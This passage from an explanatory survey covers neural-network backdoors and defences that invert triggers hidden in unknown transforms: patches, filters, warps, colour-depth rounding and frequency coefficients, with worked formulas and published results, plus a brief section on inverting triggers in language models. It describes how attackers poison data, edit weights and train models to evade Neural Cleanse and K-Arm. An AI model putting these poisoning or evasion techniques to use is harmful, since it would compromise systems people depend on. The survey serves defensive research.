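# Backdoor defences for neural networks when the trigger's transform is unknown

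## Backdoors, triggers and the transforms that hide them

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when an input carries a change chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker usually wants every image with the trigger to be classified as one particular class, the target label. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anybody as Bill Gates when a certain symbol appears on or near the face. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Some researchers call backdoors "Trojans".

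In *BadNets*, the best-known early demonstration of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. The backdoor persisted when they retrained the classifier from American to Swedish signs, and the new model did 25% worse on average whenever the trigger was present.

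A Post-it note used as a trigger is easy to picture and proved fairly easy to search for. An attacker can instead use a colour filter, a slight warp of the whole picture, a rounding of the pixel values or a change to a few frequency coefficients, all of which are harder to picture and to search for. The defender rarely knows which transform the attacker chose, and later papers are divided on how to defend a model without that knowledge.

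Backdoors are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model. Wang and colleagues say that an adversarial change, unlike a backdoor trigger, works only on the image it was made for and needs no tampering with the model. The first difference doesn't always hold, because researchers have also found universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool an untouched network on many images. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe an attack that trains such a perturbation into the model as the trigger. So an input change that sends many images to one label is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that anybody attacked the model.

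### How a backdoor gets in, and who can look for it

The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels to the target label, and the model learns to associate the two during ordinary training. Guo and colleagues report that on handwritten digits, poisoning 10% of the data gave the BadNets attack an ASR above 99% while lowering clean accuracy by 0.17%. They also describe a face-recognition experiment in which the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses blended into the picture, and poisoning about one image in ten thousand was enough to raise the ASR above 90%. An attacker who cannot change the labels can still poison images that already belong to the target class (a "clean-label" attack), which leaves no wrong label for an inspector to notice.

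The other route is to tamper with the model, which need not leave a trace in the training data. Gu and colleagues already considered a dishonest contractor who trains the network for a customer and may change the data, the training settings or the finished weights. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edit the weights directly and argue that this gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning does. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, review later variants, including an attack that flips a single bit of the stored weights while the model is in use.

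A defender who trains a model on data from outside sources can inspect the data, remove suspicious samples and retrain. This isn't possible when a third party supplies the trained model, so Nguyen and Tran (2021) set training-time defences aside in *WaNet*.

A person who downloads a finished model typically has its weights and a few clean, correctly labelled images. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *ABS* that many published models come with about one test image per class. This defender has never seen the trigger, so the usual tool is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that acts as a trigger in the model. Trigger inversion works the same way whether the attacker poisoned data or edited weights, and much of the work on unknown transforms is aimed at this defender.

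The operator of a running system may have only the incoming inputs and the model's answers to them, and so has to judge each input. STRIP, for instance, disturbs an input heavily and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, since a trigger tends to override the disturbance and normal image content does not. The operator has an advantage over the downloader because the trigger may appear in the inputs, but there is little time to spend on each image, as when a detector in a self-driving car has to decide before the car reaches the sign.

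Guo and colleagues observe that each defence usually works well only under its own threat model, so a detection rate achieved by inspecting training data is weak evidence of what someone who downloads a trained model could achieve. They also ask that a detector not flag clean material, since a scanner that flags every model would catch every backdoor but be useless.

### Neural Cleanse and the search for a small patch

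Trigger inversion needs a mathematical description of what it is looking for. The original one describes a patch:

x' = (1 − m)x + mt

Here x is a clean image, x' is the triggered image, t is a pattern of pixel colours, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the image is unchanged; where m is 1, the pattern replaces it; and values in between blend the two. For a white square in the corner, m is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere.

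Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, rests on a simple expectation about size. To turn every image into, say, a "speed limit" in a clean model, one has to paint over a good deal of each image. If a backdoor leads to that label, the trigger is a shortcut, and the change required can be no larger than the trigger itself. The method therefore takes each label in turn, supposes that it is the target, and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

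ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model f assigns the altered images to the label y. The second is the sum of the mask values, with a weight λ that the program adjusts as it goes so that more than 99% of the images still change label. The outcome is one candidate trigger per label, as small as the optimiser could make it.

An outlier test then compares the sizes. Suppose the five labels of a small classifier need masks of 12, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 95 and the median distance from it is 5. A mask's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 × 5, where the constant 1.4826 puts the result on the scale of a normal distribution. A mask with an index above 2 counts as an outlier. The 12-pixel mask scores about 11. The 110-pixel mask also scores slightly over 2, which shows why the test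 is restricted to unusually small masks.

The search worked on the patch attacks of its day. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, all of which had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions all stayed below 2. For a 16-pixel patch on handwritten digits, the search returned a mask of size 12 in the same place. But on a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 untargeted labels along with the attacker's target. On a model whose attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons, it found a different trigger that also worked, with a mask of about 311 where the original measured 3,481, in a different part of the image. Scanning the face model took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all, although dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

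The assumption that triggers are small can fail even when the trigger is an ordinary patch. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse caught every patch that covered up to 4% of the image and none that covered more than 6%. They point out that an attacker has no strong reason to keep the patch small, since nobody sees it until the attack.

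### Triggers outside pixel space

A larger patch is still a patch, and a more patient search might find it. The deeper difficulty is that "small" depends on how one writes the image down. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, put this into a more general definition:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mt)

The transform φ re-expresses the image in another form, and φ⁻¹ turns that form back into pixels. The mask m and pattern t now apply to the re-expressed image. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula reduces to the patch formula. Otherwise the defender has to find φ as well as m and t for every label.

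The discrete cosine transform represents a row of four pixels as a mixture of four cosine waves, with one coefficient for each wave. In the orthonormal version (DCT-II, with coefficients numbered from 0), coefficient 2 is half of (first pixel − second − third + fourth). For the row 100, 102, 104, 106, this coefficient is 0. If the trigger sets it to 8 and leaves the other three coefficients alone, the pixels change by +4, −4, −4 and +4, and the row becomes 104, 98, 100, 110.

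The trigger needs a mask of only size one in frequency, but it changes all four pixels. In a 32-by-32 image, changing one coefficient of the two-dimensional transform alters all 1,024 pixels of a colour channel, so a search for small pixel masks is poorly suited to finding such a trigger. Neural Cleanse does allow faint blends and penalises them less than full overwrites, but a blend pulls every pixel towards a fixed colour, so it cannot add the same value of 4 to a dark pixel and a bright one.

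In the row 100, 90, 90, 100, coefficient 2 is already 10, so the same trigger lowers it by 2 to reach 8, and the pixels change by −1, +1, +1 and −1. These changes have the opposite signs to the previous ones and are a quarter of the size. A trigger that is constant in one space can therefore look different on every image in another, and a defence that expects a constant pixel pattern will not find one. Attacks built on frequency coefficients are only one family among several.

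UNICORN sorts the known attacks by the space in which they act. The patch is the standard example of a pixel-space trigger.

Photo filters belong to what has been called signal space. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers: Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and raises the contrast, and Gotham, which turns it black and white with bluish undertones. Each filter applies the same transform to every photograph, but the change to any given pixel depends on the photograph. These backdoors reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

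WaNet, the warping attack of Nguyen and Tran, is the example for feature space. They lay a coarse grid over the image, 4 by 4 points in their main experiments, and give each point a small random push. Interpolating between the points yields a smooth field that sets where each pixel takes its colour from. The attacker draws this field once and uses it for all images. The warp only moves what is already in the image, so a patch of plain sky hardly changes. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 99.55%. People who tried to tell warped images from originals were wrong 28% of the time, against 7.4% for patches.

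Rounding is the numerical-space case. In the attack of Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, the trigger is a reduction in colour depth, by default from the usual 8 bits per channel to 5. Each value from 0 to 255 moves to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced levels:

T(x) = round(31x/255) × 255/31

Rounding lowers a pixel value of 100 to about 98.7 and raises a value of 103 to about 106.9. No pixel moves by much more than 4, and dithering then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to prevent visible bands. The attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 99.91%, and human inspectors did about as well as chance. Plain truncation, which is similar to this rounding, fits the general definition of a trigger if φ writes each value in binary, m selects the last three bits, and t sets them to zero.

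Researchers do not use the same names for the spaces. Liu and colleagues classify their filters under "feature space", while UNICORN uses "signal" for them. In most other contexts, feature space means the activations of an intermediate layer of the network. Abbasi and colleagues use another classification, which groups frequency triggers with blended ones. A claim that a defence handles "feature-space attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classification it uses.

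The general definition fits some attacks better than others. Overwriting the same coordinates with the same values a second time changes nothing, whatever φ is. Rounding behaves the same way, but warping an image twice bends it further. No invertible φ can therefore turn a warp exactly into an overwrite with an all-or-nothing mask, so the definition needs partial masks or approximation to cover warps. It is best read as a description of where to search, though this description is loose for some triggers.

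Using a transform as the trigger does not by itself hide a backdoor from a pixel search. Nguyen and Tran found that their first warped models had learned small pixel artefacts left by the warp, which allowed Neural Cleanse to detect the backdoor. They therefore added a training step called noise mode, in which some images go through a randomly disturbed version of the warp and keep their correct labels. This forces the network to learn the exact warp and ignore the artefacts. BppAttack takes a similar precaution by training against adversarial perturbations that would otherwise serve as an accidental second trigger. Both precautions require control over training, so an attacker who can only add poisoned images to someone else's dataset may leave behind the kind of pixel shortcut that a patch search detects.

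### Two meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. A universal trigger works on any input, so the model outputs the target label whether the trigger is stamped on an image of a cat, a truck or a frog. A universal defence works against any type of trigger. A method that depends on universal triggers may still be far from a universal defence.

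Neural Cleanse is such a method, as a comparison in *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows. For each of several attacks, the paper used Neural Cleanse to separate 20 backdoored models from 20 clean ones, a task on which guessing would score 0.50. It scored 0.88 on universal patches, 0.65 on the warp, and 0.55 and 0.45 on two Instagram filters, Nashville and Toaster. With forty models, the filter scores are no better than guessing. In the warped model that the paper illustrates, Neural Cleanse did recover a trigger, but it was so large that it could pass for a natural feature of the target class. A clean classifier will also answer "cat" for any photograph with a big enough cat pasted onto it, so the recovered trigger did not look suspicious by size alone.

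Their test also included label-specific patches, which flip images of one chosen class and leave the others alone. Neural Cleanse scored 0.53 on these, although such a patch is an ordinary pixel trigger that no transform hides. The search fails because it looks for a single small change that flips images of every class, and this backdoor doesn't create one. Wang and colleagues had foreseen that an attacker might restrict a trigger in this way and proposed an extension to handle it. Even a defence given the right φ for every attack would still have to be told, or work out, which inputs the trigger is meant to affect.

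## Listing candidate transforms and searching each one

A search can only find triggers that its formula describes. Neural Cleanse looks for patches, and in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues it did no better than guessing when the trigger was one of two Instagram filters. The comparison also included ABS, a scanner by Liu and colleagues, which raises the activity of individual neurons to find those that push many images towards one label, then searches for a trigger that activates them. ABS was tested in two settings, one that describes the trigger as a patch and one that describes it as a colour filter. Each score in the table is the share of 40 models, 20 backdoored and 20 clean, that a scanner classified correctly.

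| Scanner | Universal patch | Label-specific patch | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, patch setting | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, filter setting | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Scanners built from attack samples | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

In its filter setting, ABS searches for the coefficients of a linear transformation layer instead of a mask and pattern. This works well for the Instagram filter Nashville, which mostly changes the values in one colour channel, and the score on Nashville rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The score on Toaster, another Instagram filter, hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues explain that one linear template may not represent every filter because filters have different effects. In their example of a warped model, the filter setting recovered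 a trigger with an attack success rate of only 0.2, so ABS classified the model as clean. A mismatched template can still be useful, as the filter setting scored 0.80 on universal patches.

The last row indicates how much a good description helps. Cheng and colleagues derived those scanners from ten triggered images of each attack, which a defender facing an unknown trigger does not have. Without such samples, a defender can run every available setting in turn and flag the model if any of them finds a trigger, as many scanners already do. Cheng and colleagues object that this works only if the defender knows the details of the attack beforehand, as contestants did in TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The organisers announced the types, sizes and possible positions of the triggers before each round.

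The case for explicit search is still strong. A defender who can describe a type of trigger can search for it without having seen an example. If the search finds a trigger, people can look at it, apply it to fresh images and count how many predictions change. An alarm based on odd-looking weights gives them nothing comparable to examine. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, though it needed a lot of computing.

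### How DeBackdoor searches

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeBackdoor* that a backdoor is of little use to an attacker unless its trigger works nearly every time. A backdoored model must therefore have some trigger with a high attack success rate (ASR), and a good enough search over the right kind of trigger should find it. Their defender is a developer who receives one finished model and a few clean images, and can run the model but cannot see inside it.

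The method begins with templates, each of which lists the quantities that define one kind of trigger. For a patch, these are its location, size, shape and pixel pattern. For a blend, which lies faintly over the whole picture, they are the pattern and its strength at each pixel. For a warp, they are the horizontal and vertical shifts at each point of WaNet's grid, which may have 3 to 6 points a side. Even the finest grid has only 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 numbers, while a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072.

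The fourth template is for LIRA, an attack that trains a second network to add different faint noise to each image. Popovic and colleagues search for a single fixed noise pattern, with a tight limit on its strength, rather than trying to reconstruct that network. This works because the attack creates fixed triggers as a by-product.

Next, the search needs a score that can tell a slightly better trigger from a slightly worse one. ASR is too coarse for this, because a small improvement often changes no prediction at all. DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version, the continuous attack success rate (cASR). For each image with the trigger in place, let δ be the model's probability for the target label minus its highest probability for any other label. Over b images,

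cASR = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where λ controls how sharply the score switches from 0 to 1. Take λ = 10 and an image for which the target label gets a probability of 0.30 and its strongest rival 0.60. Then δ is −0.3, and the image contributes about 0.05. If a change to the trigger moves the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.50, the contribution rises to 0.27. Plain ASR would count the image as a failure both times.

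Popovic and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.6, which does not fit their published formula. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so cASR cannot exceed 65% with that λ, yet they report values above 99%. Their program presumably uses the model's raw scores or scales λ differently.

Simulated annealing then improves the trigger by trial and error. The program starts from a random trigger and makes a small random change, which for a patch means altering a pixel, moving the patch or reshaping it. The program keeps any change that raises cASR. It may also keep a change that lowers cASR, with a probability that starts near 1 and approaches 0 as the search proceeds. Accepting some worse triggers helps the search escape from a trigger that is better than all its neighbours but still poor. The program needs only forward passes through the model, so it also works on a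 model behind an online interface if the interface returns a score for every class, not just the winning label.

The standard setting is 10,000 steps with 32 images, which takes 320,000 predictions if the program stores the current trigger's score. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that annealing reaches the best solution given enough steps, but those proofs don't guarantee that 10,000 steps are enough.

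A trigger that works for one target label does not work for the others, so the program repeats the whole search for each label. It normally flags the model if any label reaches a cASR above 95%. DeBackdoor tests each label separately, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the labels and can detect a backdoor only if the attacker's target stands out. Testing labels separately helps against "all-to-all" attacks, where the trigger sends every class to a different target and no single label stands out. For these attacks, the program searches with images from one source class at a time.

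### Results by trigger type

On WaNet, DeBackdoor separated clean from backdoored models perfectly on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average cASR was 99.9% for backdoored models and 28.8% for clean ones. Of two earlier black-box detectors, AEVA performed at about chance level and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits. Both were designed around patches, so the warp template probably explains much of the difference. However, the attack drew its grid sizes from 3 to 6, exactly the range in the template. Popovic and colleagues justify this by saying that a warp outside the range is either visible or ineffective, but they did not test the search against one.

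On LIRA, DeBackdoor again ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. But the average cASR of the backdoored models was only 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% in the all-to-all version on traffic signs, so a defender who applied the 95% threshold would miss many of them. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a template only approximates the attack. Clean models scored between 10% and 16% here, which left plenty of room to lower it, but a developer with a single model and no clean ones for comparison wouldn't know that.

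Another set of tests used patches, blends and filters on four image datasets. When the trigger worked on images of every class, DeBackdoor caught all the patch backdoors, at least 90% of the blends and at least 96% of the filters on each dataset. It raised false alarms on at most 4% of clean models. Backdoors that affected only one source class were harder to detect. On traffic signs, DeBackdoor caught 76% of these blend backdoors and 74% of the filter backdoors. FreeEagle, a detector that examines the model's internal activations, caught 84% of the same filter backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

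DeBackdoor also worked on a trigger that none of its written-out templates describes. The attack made a model misclassify pictures of rams only when the ram stood in a green meadow. DeBackdoor detected every such model with no false alarms, while FreeEagle detected 62%.

For the warp and the learned noise, Popovic and colleagues configured the search to suit the attack they were testing. A defender who doesn't know the trigger type has to run all the templates, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If four templates each flagged 4% of clean models independently, together they would flag about 15%. The false alarms may well overlap more than this, which would lower the figure, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the separate results.

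Popovic and colleagues compare their method, DeBackdoor, with antivirus software, which checks a file against a list of known threats. DeBackdoor may miss a new kind of attack until somebody writes a template for it, but a new attack that resembles an old one can still match an existing template. For example, the patch template detected a later attack that uses a separate network to generate patches with varying patterns and positions. The paper has no template specifically for triggers that overwrite frequency coefficients, so a defender worried about them would have to add one.

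### What a full scan costs

Each new template adds to the running time. For a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Popovic and colleagues report that searching for one target label on one V100 graphics processor (GPU) takes 66.44 seconds for patches, 52.62 for blends, 17.57 for warps and 8.65 for learned noise. Together, the four searches take about 145 seconds. If the time per search stays constant, the total grows as follows.

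| What the defender searches | Number of label searches | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 target labels | 10 | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 target labels | 1,000 | 40 hours |
| Every source-target pair among 1,000 labels | 999,000 | 4.6 years |

The search is practical for ten labels, and 40 hours may be acceptable for a model that will steer cars. The third row shows how long the search takes when it looks for triggers that affect only one source class. Assuming constant time also probably underestimates the time needed for 1,000 labels. Popovic and colleagues found that running time rises linearly with the number of model parameters, and a model with 1,000 labels is usually larger than one trained on CIFAR-10.

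Searches for different labels are independent, so a defender can run them in parallel. With 1,000 GPUs, the 4.6 years shrink to about 40 hours, though the total computation is still roughly 40,000 GPU-hours for one model. Extra GPUs can't do much to shorten an individual search, because each annealing step starts from the previous step's result.

The list of candidates can grow quickly for frequency triggers. Suppose a defender divides an image's spectrum into 16 bands. Covering every possible trigger location takes 16 searches if the trigger occupies a single band, 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 if it may occupy any unbroken range of bands, and 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 if it may occupy any combination. Searching individual coefficients instead of bands makes the list even longer, because one colour channel of a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 coefficients and therefore 523,776 possible pairs.

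At 8.65 seconds per candidate per label, the shortest of the CIFAR-10 times above, a search over ten labels would take 23 minutes for the single bands, 3.3 hours for the unbroken ranges, 66 days for all combinations of bands, and 1.4 years for all pairs of coefficients.

The defender can cover every combination of bands with one search that may change all 16, because the search can leave any band as it is. Neural Cleanse does the same with pixels, using a mask over the whole image instead of a separate search for each possible patch. But a wider search can also find more triggers that nobody planted. Popovic and colleagues found that with a loose enough limit on the size of the change, their program produced effective triggers even for clean models. A defender who searches the whole spectrum therefore needs a strict limit on how much the trigger may change, and has to assume that the attacker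 stayed within it.

### Why a search can succeed without trying everything

Small parameter counts and size limits reduce the number of candidates, but the remaining spaces are usually far too large to enumerate. DeBackdoor needs only 10,000 search steps because it assumes an almost correct trigger partly works. A patch one pixel away from the correct position should raise the target label's score a little, and the search can follow that improvement. DeBackdoor also assumes one trigger works on many images, so 32 images are enough to judge a candidate.

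In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) examine the search without such clues. They prove that if exactly one of H known candidates works and each query shows only whether the model returned the target label, even the best method that never fails may need H − 1 queries. For the 523,776 pairs of coefficients, that is 523,775 queries, even with the values to write into them already known. Random guessing takes a similar number of tries. If a fraction ρ of the candidates works, (1/ρ) ln(2/p) guesses are enough to keep the risk of failure below p, given enough images to judge each guess. If one candidate in a thousand works and the acceptable risk is 5%, that is 3,689 guesses.

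A search can take far fewer queries if the labels returned for failed triggers are informative. Hwang and Seok trained a family of 48 classifiers, each with its own trigger, so that these labels revealed which classifier was being searched. Finding the right trigger took five queries, compared with 47 when the searcher learned only whether each attempt had hit the target. In a second family, whose labels were less informative, it took 15. The two families returned each label equally often on average, and every candidate trigger had the same ASR in both, so a defender can't predict the length of a search from these statistics alone. The classifiers were artificial, and an attacker has no reason to train a model that reveals its trigger.

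Their last experiment is closer to practice. Each candidate was a set of white pixels in an 8-by-8 region, which allows 2⁶⁴ sets, and testing a candidate took 96 predictions. An adaptive search that could test about 340 candidates found a trigger with an ASR of at least 90% in 87% of trials on ordinary BadNets models. It succeeded in 8% of trials on models trained with GRASP, an attack that makes the backdoor respond to a narrower range of approximate triggers. It never succeeded on a variant of BELT, which trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers. Hwang and Seok had used the same models while developing the search, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. Still, the trigger type was the same throughout and lay inside the search space, so having the correct template did not guarantee success.

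### Dividing the effort among labels and templates

Most labels in a backdoored model are not the target, so time spent on them is largely wasted. Neural Cleanse has a shortcut that drops unpromising labels after a few steps, but this can drop the true target. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a TrojAI model with 14 labels in which the true target still had one of the larger triggers after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the best five labels discarded it.

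Their alternative, K-Arm, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. Each "arm" is a search for one target label or one source-target pair, which makes N + N(N − 1) = N² arms for N labels. Every arm first gets two rounds of optimisation. After that, the scheduler picks the most promising arm 70% of the time and a random one otherwise, so a slow starter can still recover. It rates an arm by

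(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size

with β set to 100,000. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would reward triggers for growing.) The first term favours triggers that are shrinking fast, and the second favours those that are already small.

In a sample of backdoored TrojAI models, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of models after the first two rounds. Further scheduling raised this to about 90%. In the remaining 10% or so, the true target never had the smallest trigger, so more rounds would not have identified it.

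The two opening rounds take a lot of computation when there are many arms, so Shen and colleagues added a quick screening step. Poisoning tends to raise the target label's score slightly even on clean images. K-Arm therefore keeps a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images, or at least 90% for source-target pairs. On models trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this reduced 1,000 candidate labels to 20. K-Arm then scanned for universal patches in 224 seconds, compared with about 61 hours for Neural Cleanse, and classified all 14 test models correctly.

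If the same screening worked for DeBackdoor's four templates, the 40-hour scan of 1,000 labels would take about 48 minutes. That is not yet a safe assumption. Shen and colleagues restrict their method to triggers of limited size and leave filters for future work. They also trained models to suppress the scores that reveal a backdoor. This lowered K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and to 40% with a stronger penalty, although the models' accuracy also fell from 80% to 71% and then 66%. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as Hong and colleagues did, may not produce these scores at all.

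Later methods reduce the work within each search. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, and spends only 32 optimisation steps on each class. It raises the target class's score relative to only the highest-scoring other class, which is meant to make the search converge quickly regardless of the number of classes. But the defender still has to repeat the search for every class, and each search covers only a faint added pattern that changes each pixel by at most 4 out of 255. The method also needs gradients, which a developer with DeBackdoor's restricted access does not have.

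In text, where a trigger may be a sequence of words or word fragments (tokens), the list of candidates is even longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three. The search in *CSO-LLM* (2026) ranks all single tokens for a given target class, keeps the best N, tries to extend each by another token, and repeats this until the score stops improving. With N = 100, reaching three tokens takes around ten million extensions, not counting different word orders. The earlier *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends choosing N based on the available computing power, since a larger N makes the true trigger more likely to survive. As with K-Arm, the search may discard the first token of a trigger before trying the second if the first does nothing on its own.

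All these methods divide effort among labels or candidate triggers. A defender who doesn't know the transform also has to divide it among templates. K-Arm could in principle do this by treating each combination of template and label as an arm, but its rating wouldn't carry over, because the size of a patch in pixels has no natural equivalent in the strength of a warp or the number of altered frequency coefficients. cASR would work better as a common scale, since it measures the same effect for every template. But its average for backdoored models was as low as 59% on LIRA, which has only an approximate template, and never below 97% on WaNet, whose template is exact. A scheduler that followed the highest score would therefore tend to neglect the triggers that its templates describe least well.

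## Learning the transform during the search

A fixed list of templates works only if someone has anticipated the attacker's transform. The defender can instead represent the transform with a neural network and optimise it against the suspect model, together with the mask and pattern. Neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so one network can in principle replace the patch, filter and warp templates, as well as others that nobody has written yet. The defender then runs one search per target label instead of one for each combination of label and template.

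A flexible function can change a model's answer in many ways that have nothing to do with a backdoor. Learned searches differ mainly in how they exclude those changes.

### UNICORN's pair of networks

Wang and colleagues built UNICORN on their general definition of a trigger, with a neural network P in place of the transform φ and a second network Q in place of its inverse φ⁻¹:

x' = Q((1 − m)P(x) + mt)

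P and Q are both UNets, which shrink an image in stages to gather information from all over it and then expand it back to full size. The program trains them while it adjusts the mask m and pattern t, to try to make the suspect model assign x' to the target label.

Without further conditions, this would succeed on almost any model, backdoored or clean. Q could output the same photograph of a cat for every input, and any good classifier would label it "cat". Wang and colleagues therefore add four constraints.

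The first constraint requires Q to undo P. With no mask or pattern applied, Q(P(x)) must match x to within 0.01, which rules out a network that always produces a cat. The second limits the mask to 10% of the re-expressed image, applying Neural Cleanse's assumption that triggers are small to the learned space. The third requires the finished image to have a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.85 to the original. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images region by region, and equals 1 when they are identical. When Wang and colleagues dropped this constraint, the main content of the pictures became hard to make out.

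The last constraint, disentanglement, concerns the model's internal activations. The program takes about 10% of the activations at the last convolutional layer from a triggered image and the rest from a different clean image, then feeds the mixture to the remaining layers. The classification loss for the target label should stay below 0.5, which with the usual cross-entropy loss means a probability above about 61%. The idea is that a backdoor overrides the rest of the image, while the effect of an ordinary change depends on it. Wang and colleagues checked this on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. When they replaced the other activations with those of 100 random clean images, the model still chose the target label 95.32% of the time. They assume that other successful backdoors behave the same way.

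The program enforces all four constraints with penalties that apply only while the trigger exceeds a limit. A recovered trigger can therefore end up slightly outside the limits.

### How well UNICORN recovers working triggers

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on nine network architectures, using CIFAR-10 and 200 classes of ImageNet, with ten clean images per class for the search. They measured the attack success rate of each recovered trigger on images that the search had not used (ASR-Inv). The mean was 95.60% with the four spaces weighted equally. Weighting the eight attacks equally would give about 96.0%. The lowest of the 88 results was 82.29%, for the rounding attack on a MobileNetV2.

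The table gives the ASR-Inv for CIFAR-10. The comparison with Neural Cleanse used a ResNet18, and the test of the disentanglement constraint used an EfficientNet-B0.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, ResNet18 | UNICORN, ResNet18 | UNICORN without disentanglement, EfficientNet-B0 | UNICORN, EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% | 68.08% | 98.95% |
| Blend | 90.75% | 99.74% | 64.64% | 97.89% |
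| Sine-wave stripes (SIG) | 89.69% | 99.17% | 68.78% | 95.99% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 96.54% | 63.20% | 92.42% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 94.57% | 55.42% | 95.54% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 97.50% | 70.50% | 91.41% |
| WaNet warp | 61.90% | 99.95% | 58.82% | 85.93% |
| BppAttack rounding | 55.83% | 99.33% | 70.54% | 95.89% |

Neural Cleanse scores within ten points of UNICORN on the first three triggers, which act in pixel space, and 24 to 44 points lower on the others.

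Without the disentanglement constraint, UNICORN's mean ASR-Inv fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. Removing a constraint can't worsen the best possible score on the search images, because every trigger that was allowed before is still allowed. So the drop must come from triggers that fail on new images, or from an optimiser that gets stuck without the constraint's guidance. Failure on new images would be unsurprising, because UNICORN fits two networks to only 100 images. But the constraint isn't enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, the ASR-Inv on the 1977 filter rose only from 63.63% to 70.35%.

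Recovering a working trigger helps detect a backdoor only if the same search fails on clean models. UNICORN flags a model if the trigger it recovers for any label has an ASR-Inv above 90%. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask, but UNICORN can't, because it learns a separate space for each label and mask sizes in different spaces aren't comparable. In tests on 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 models per attack, UNICORN classified 95% of models correctly for patches, 97.5% for the 1977 filter and 92.5% for the warp, compared with 95%, 52.5% and 67.5% for Neural Cleanse.

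These are good results from a small test. Wang and colleagues report no detection accuracy for the rounding attack, the blend, the stripes or the other two filters. Each of the five methods they compared raised the same number of false alarms in all three tests, so they probably used the same 20 clean models each time. UNICORN's one false alarm among 20 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate between 0.1% and 25%. The 90% threshold may also be too strict for some networks, because five of the 88 recovered triggers fell below it.

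UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. If that ratio held for the ImageNet models that Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours to scan, UNICORN would take almost a week. Wang and colleagues suggest speeding UNICORN up with K-Arm's scheduler, but the scheduler would first need a measure of progress other than mask size.

### Frequency coefficients and lossy changes

None of the eight attacks overwrites Fourier or cosine coefficients. The closest is SIG, which adds sine-wave stripes to the image. The stripes occupy only a few frequencies, but they are the same on every image, so Wang and colleagues class SIG as a pixel-space attack.

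Overwriting a coefficient has a different effect. Let b be the wave that belongs to the coefficient in an orthonormal cosine transform, c(x) the coefficient's current value, and v the value that the trigger writes. The triggered image is then

x' = x + (v − c(x))b

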